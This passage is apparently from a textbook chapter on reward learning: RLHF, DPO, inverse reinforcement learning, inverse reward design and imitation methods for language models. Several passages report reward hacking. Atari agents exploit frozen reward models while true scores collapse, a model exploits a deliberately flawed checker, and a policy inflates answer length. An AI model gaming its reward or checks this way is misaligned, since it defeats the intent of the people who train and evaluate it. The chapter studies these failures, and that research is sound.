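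*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same loop to Reddit posts. The researchers first trained a model to imitate human-written summaries. They then asked people to choose between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained the summariser to score well on it. These last three steps could be repeated. The difference between two summaries' rewards is again the Bradley–Terry log odds that the first is better, so a difference of 2 means odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Researchers now call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

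Comparisons are also easier to collect for text than for robots. A language model can generate two answers to the same question with very little computation, and a person can read them without first learning to play a game.

### Judges make mistakes too

The Bradley–Terry model treats a judge's mistakes as random. Suppose that judges pick the longer of two equally good answers 88% of the time. The best-fitting reward gives the longer answer 2 extra points, and a model trained on it learns to pad its answers. Asking more judges with the same habit only reinforces the error, as more observation did in the commuter example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common faults in this kind of data.

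Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to comparisons, so anyone who uses them has to assume that judges mostly choose what they prefer, which is easy to accept when the judges are comparing backflips.

Roboticists knew early on that judges are unreliable. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag modelled the errors experts make by mistake or from lack of interest. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% among their human judges, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, their judges also cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball for an easy hit after the restart.

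Recent evidence suggests that the problem is worse for questions about values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often produce an answer on the spot without holding any real opinion. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so they did not average out. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These figures come from harm ratings, not comparisons, but judges with no settled opinion will have the same difficulty with either.

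In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people chose between two unfamiliar texts, and the experimenter secretly switched their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the switches. This suggests that asking judges to check their own answers won't catch many errors, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people may have forgotten them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which paid judges work may also shift their answers systematically, and that training a policy on those answers can amplify the shift. It proposes a way to check for this but does not measure the size of the effect.

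### Exploiting the learned reward

Even when the judges are accurate, a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what they compared. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the reward model's scores while the true game scores collapsed.

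The usual test of a reward model, which counts how often it picks the preferred answer, can miss such a failure. Wu deliberately corrupted some of the comparisons used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of them halved the reward signal, yet the test results barely changed. With half the comparisons corrupted, choosing the answer with the highest score was no better than choosing at random. There was probably little left to learn from such data, but the highest score still rose steadily as the number of answers to choose from grew.

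In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they stopped collecting comparisons. If the comparisons continued, a judge would see the agent using the loophole and mark it down. This works when the judge can recognise the loophole in a clip lasting under two seconds, but it doesn't help when the judge believes a fluent wrong answer.

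## Whether training on human feedback is still inverse reinforcement learning

Training a chatbot on people's comparisons is IRL in the broad sense of inferring a reward from any human signal, including a comparison, a push on a robot's arm or a written instruction. In the narrow sense, IRL infers a reward from demonstrations, as Ng and Russell's algorithms did, so the switch to comparisons abandoned it. Since 2024, several groups have returned to demonstrations as a source of rewards for language models.

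### Human signals as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made the broad sense precise. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. To learn from the choice, a robot needs to know which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The person picks option c\* from the set C with probability

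$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here r(ξ) is the total reward of a trajectory ξ, and ψ(c) is the trajectory, or mixture of trajectories, that option c stands for. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with ψ added so that it also covers signals that are not robot behaviour.

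For a comparison, C contains the two behaviours being compared and each represents only itself, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have demonstrated, and the formula becomes the original maximum-entropy model.

The off switch is a less obvious case. Pressing it counts as choosing for the robot to stop where it is, and leaving it alone counts as choosing for the robot to carry on. Suppose a robot considers two rewards equally likely. Under the first, carrying on is worth 2 more than stopping, and under the second it is worth 2 less. With β = 1, the person presses the switch 12% of the time under the first reward and 88% under the second. After a press, the robot should therefore raise the probability of the second reward from 50% to 88% and avoid similar plans in future.

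| Signal | Options the person had | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour they could have shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The planned movement, bent to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Everything they might have said | Any behaviour that obeys it |
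| Written reward | Every reward they might have written | The behaviour it produces in training |

A large set of options can make a choice more informative. In one example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but it shows nothing about the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have walked somewhere else.

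The disadvantage is that the robot has to guess which options the person had. It can't be wrong about which two clips it showed someone, but it can easily be wrong about whether Ruth could have got a doctor's appointment in March.

Because every signal has the same kind of formula, a robot can combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, or work out which signal to ask for next. In small simulated tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to ask for demonstrations when the robot knew little about the reward, and for comparisons later on. Ibarz and colleagues had already used the two in that order for Atari games.

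Jeon and colleagues do not expect the formula to fit every kind of feedback, and they warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand. Because the formula relies on Boltzmann rationality, it also has trouble with systematic mistakes.

### A written reward and an unbroken vase

Two of the signals that fit this scheme don't look like feedback. The first is a reward function that somebody wrote down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never considered.

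A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that she probably wrote a reward that works well in the places where she tested it. If w\* contains the true weights and w̃ the ones she wrote, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

where φ̃ is the robot's average feature totals when it follows w̃ on the training maps. Those maps contain no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same φ̃. Alice's reward is therefore good evidence about grass and no evidence at all about lava.

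Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. Suppose it assigns equal probability to lava weights of −5, 0 and 5, and going around reduces the reward by 0.2. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises its average reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, here −5, so it goes around.

In simulation, this reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements and no feature for lava. It worked less well when a program first classified each square as grass, dirt or target, because the reward was then no longer a weighted sum of the measurements, which made the inference harder. The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method assumes that a designer's errors are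 random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test it on real designers.

The other surprising signal is the state of a room when the robot arrives. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a room that Alice often crosses, she has presumably been walking around it.

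Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of all crossings, and someone who did care never would. Even if the robot has never seen Alice and starts with even odds that she cares, an intact vase after one crossing raises that probability to two thirds. After ten crossings, the probability is 99.9%, because someone who didn't care would have left the vase standing only once in 1,024 times.

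Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that considers the pasts that could have led to the present state and weights them using the maximum causal entropy model. In a small simulated orchard with two apples already in a basket, their robot inferred that it should pick apples, although its written reward was zero everywhere. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and didn't want batteries lying around, because it could not tell these two preferences apart from the evidence.

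The method fails where people have had no chance to do damage. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the fact that it was unbroken was no evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot broke it. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot hand-written features and complete knowledge of the dynamics. Without the dynamics, a robot could not tell whether people had put the apples in the basket or the apples had fallen there.

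### Is RLHF a form of IRL?

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) argue that training on human feedback is still inverse reinforcement learning. They model text generation as an MDP. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, to the end. The dynamics are therefore known and deterministic. Only the reward is missing, as in Ng and Russell's original problem, and developers have to infer it from data about people.

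They apply the same description to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the fact that a policy can reveal a reward. Suppose a model π is the best one for some reward, given a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model π₀. Then the difference in reward between two answers to the same question is

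$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \lambda \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \right]$$

If λ = 1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other, their rewards differ by log 4, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the comparisons, so it fits a reward without storing one separately.

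One good reason not to call training on human feedback IRL is that a judge who picks the better of two answers is not pursuing a goal through a series of actions. Russell's bee reveals what it wants by working to get it, while the judge only gives an opinion about somebody else's work. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish IRL from RLHF on this basis, since IRL learns from demonstrations and the learner's own behaviour instead of paired preferences. Sun and van der Schaar themselves list preference-based methods separately from IRL in a table of problem settings.

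The other reason is that fitting a reward to comparisons does not invert a model of planning. An IRL algorithm has to predict what someone with a given reward would do, so it needs the dynamics, a discount factor and at least a partial solution to the forward problem. A reward model for whole answers needs none of these. RLHF uses reinforcement learning only afterwards, to train the chatbot on the learned reward.

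Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe traditional IRL as repeatedly solving for a policy. They propose learning rewards from expert data without that step, but still call the result IRL. How researchers use the term is therefore unlikely to settle whether training on human feedback is still IRL.

The difference in method matters in practice, whatever RLHF is called. A small error in the discount factor can ruin a reward inferred from demonstrations, but it can't affect a reward fitted to comparisons of whole answers, because that calculation doesn't use a discount factor. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't apply to RLHF, because there is no expert to match. Both approaches need an assumption about how people make mistakes. RLHF seems best described as solving the same problem as IRL with different evidence and an easier calculation.

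### Rewards from written answers

Language models also learn from demonstrations in the ordinary sense. Before RLHF, developers usually train a model to reproduce good answers, one token at a time. This step, supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning. It has the same weakness as in robotics, since the model learns to continue an expert's text but later has to continue text it wrote itself.

Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, showed that one form of IRL differs from supervised fine-tuning by a single term. For each token a in the expert's text, it minimises

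$$\lambda\,\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2 \;-\; \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where s and s′ are the text before and after the token, v is a learned value for each, and λ sets the strength of the first term. The second term is supervised fine-tuning. The expression in the large brackets is the reward that the model's behaviour implies, the logarithm of its policy plus shaping, much as in Cao and colleagues' formula. The method therefore copies the expert while keeping the implied reward small. It also links each choice to the value of the text that follows, which plain fine-tuning ignores. With λ = 0, only fine-tuning remains.

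They tested this on summarising, translation and school mathematics, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, small even then. The method gave modest gains in quality and larger gains in the variety of the answers. Nobody knows the true reward behind a human summary, so they checked whether the inferred reward correlated with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, reached 0.65 for summaries of Reddit posts, but was 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. The same calculation for a model with plain fine-tuning gave correlations close to zero. The correlation was probably lowest for mathematics because the official score depends only on the final number, while the inferred reward covers every step.

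### Rewarding resemblance to an expert

Other recent methods adapt GAIL's contest between a learner and a discriminator to language models. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a single language model for both roles. The model writes an answer to a question, then acts as a critic that compares this answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Without the option of a tie, the critic would be guessing as the answers became equally good, and its guesses would be useless as a reward.

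Cai and colleagues used only questions and expert answers, with no human comparisons and no program to check the results. On a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, their method beat the best alternative with the same limits by 13.7 percentage points and nearly matched training with a program that checks each answer. The advantage was 8.2 points on harder mathematics and 19.1 points in poetry, where GPT-5 judged how often each method's poems beat expert poems.

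*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) does use a checking program. The reward is the checker's score, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, multiplied by a second network's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. A correct repair to a computer program therefore earns a high reward only if it also looks like a human repair. Models trained on the checker alone tended to rewrite the whole program, even when told not to. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed about as small as people's.

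The demonstrations also protected against a faulty objective. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, a model trained on the checker alone exploited the flaw. With the combined reward, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with very little cheating. But when Damani and colleagues removed the checker from the program-repair task, accuracy did not improve. A demonstration shows how large an edit is but only implies that the edit is correct. Cai and colleagues' critic was probably better at judging correctness because it could reason about two answers side by side.

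In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) wanted a reward that people could read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the answer's length, and the mix of topics it covers. A simple classifier learns to use these features to separate the demonstrations from the model's answers, and its score becomes the reward. As the model changes, the classifier retrains on the model's latest answers.

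They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 demonstrations, half addressed to adults and half to children. An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The win rates exclude ties.

| Training | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 68.4–75.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 75.7–81.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 78.9–84.7% |
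| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 83.0–88.2% |

The demonstrations evidently contained something useful that supervised fine-tuning had missed. But despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote these demonstrations, not people. The result shows that a small model can learn more from a larger model's answers, but it is still unclear whether people's own writing would work as well. The comparison with DPO also doesn't test demonstrations against human judgements, because DPO's "preferred" answers were the same demonstrations and its "rejected" answers were the model's own. On a second model, Gemma, PARED after fine-tuning reached only 61.8%, while simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%.

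The readable reward helped Wiliński and colleagues find a fault. When they stopped retraining the classifier, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 and the win rate fell to 58.1%. They could see from the classifier's weights that this happened because it had learned to treat length as a sign of an expert answer. Ibarz and colleagues had seen a similar failure in Atari games when they stopped updating their reward models, but those models were neural networks, whose weights would not have shown the cause as directly.

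The adversarial methods all reward an answer for resembling an expert's. They are useful for training, but like GAIL, they are not designed to infer what the expert wanted, and they reward an expert's bad habits along with the good ones.

### Inferring what a trained model optimises

Russell asked in 1998 what an animal is maximising. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about language models. They had trained the models themselves, so they could compare the inferred reward with the one used in training, an advantage over studying bees or taxi drivers.

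In one study, researchers used RLHF to make two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) produce less toxic text. They then treated the trained models' outputs as expert demonstrations and looked for a reward that scored these outputs above toxic ones from before RLHF. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. New models trained on these rewards produced about as little toxic text as the original RLHF models.

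The old ambiguity also reappeared in the 60 reward models that Joselowitz and colleagues obtained from successive rounds of training on the smaller model. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, yet some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. It is a weakness for an auditor who wants to know what a particular model is optimising, because the candidates may disagree about text unlike anything in the test. The researchers also knew in advance to look for toxicity and chose their examples accordingly. An auditor looking for a goal that nobody intended would not know which examples to collect.
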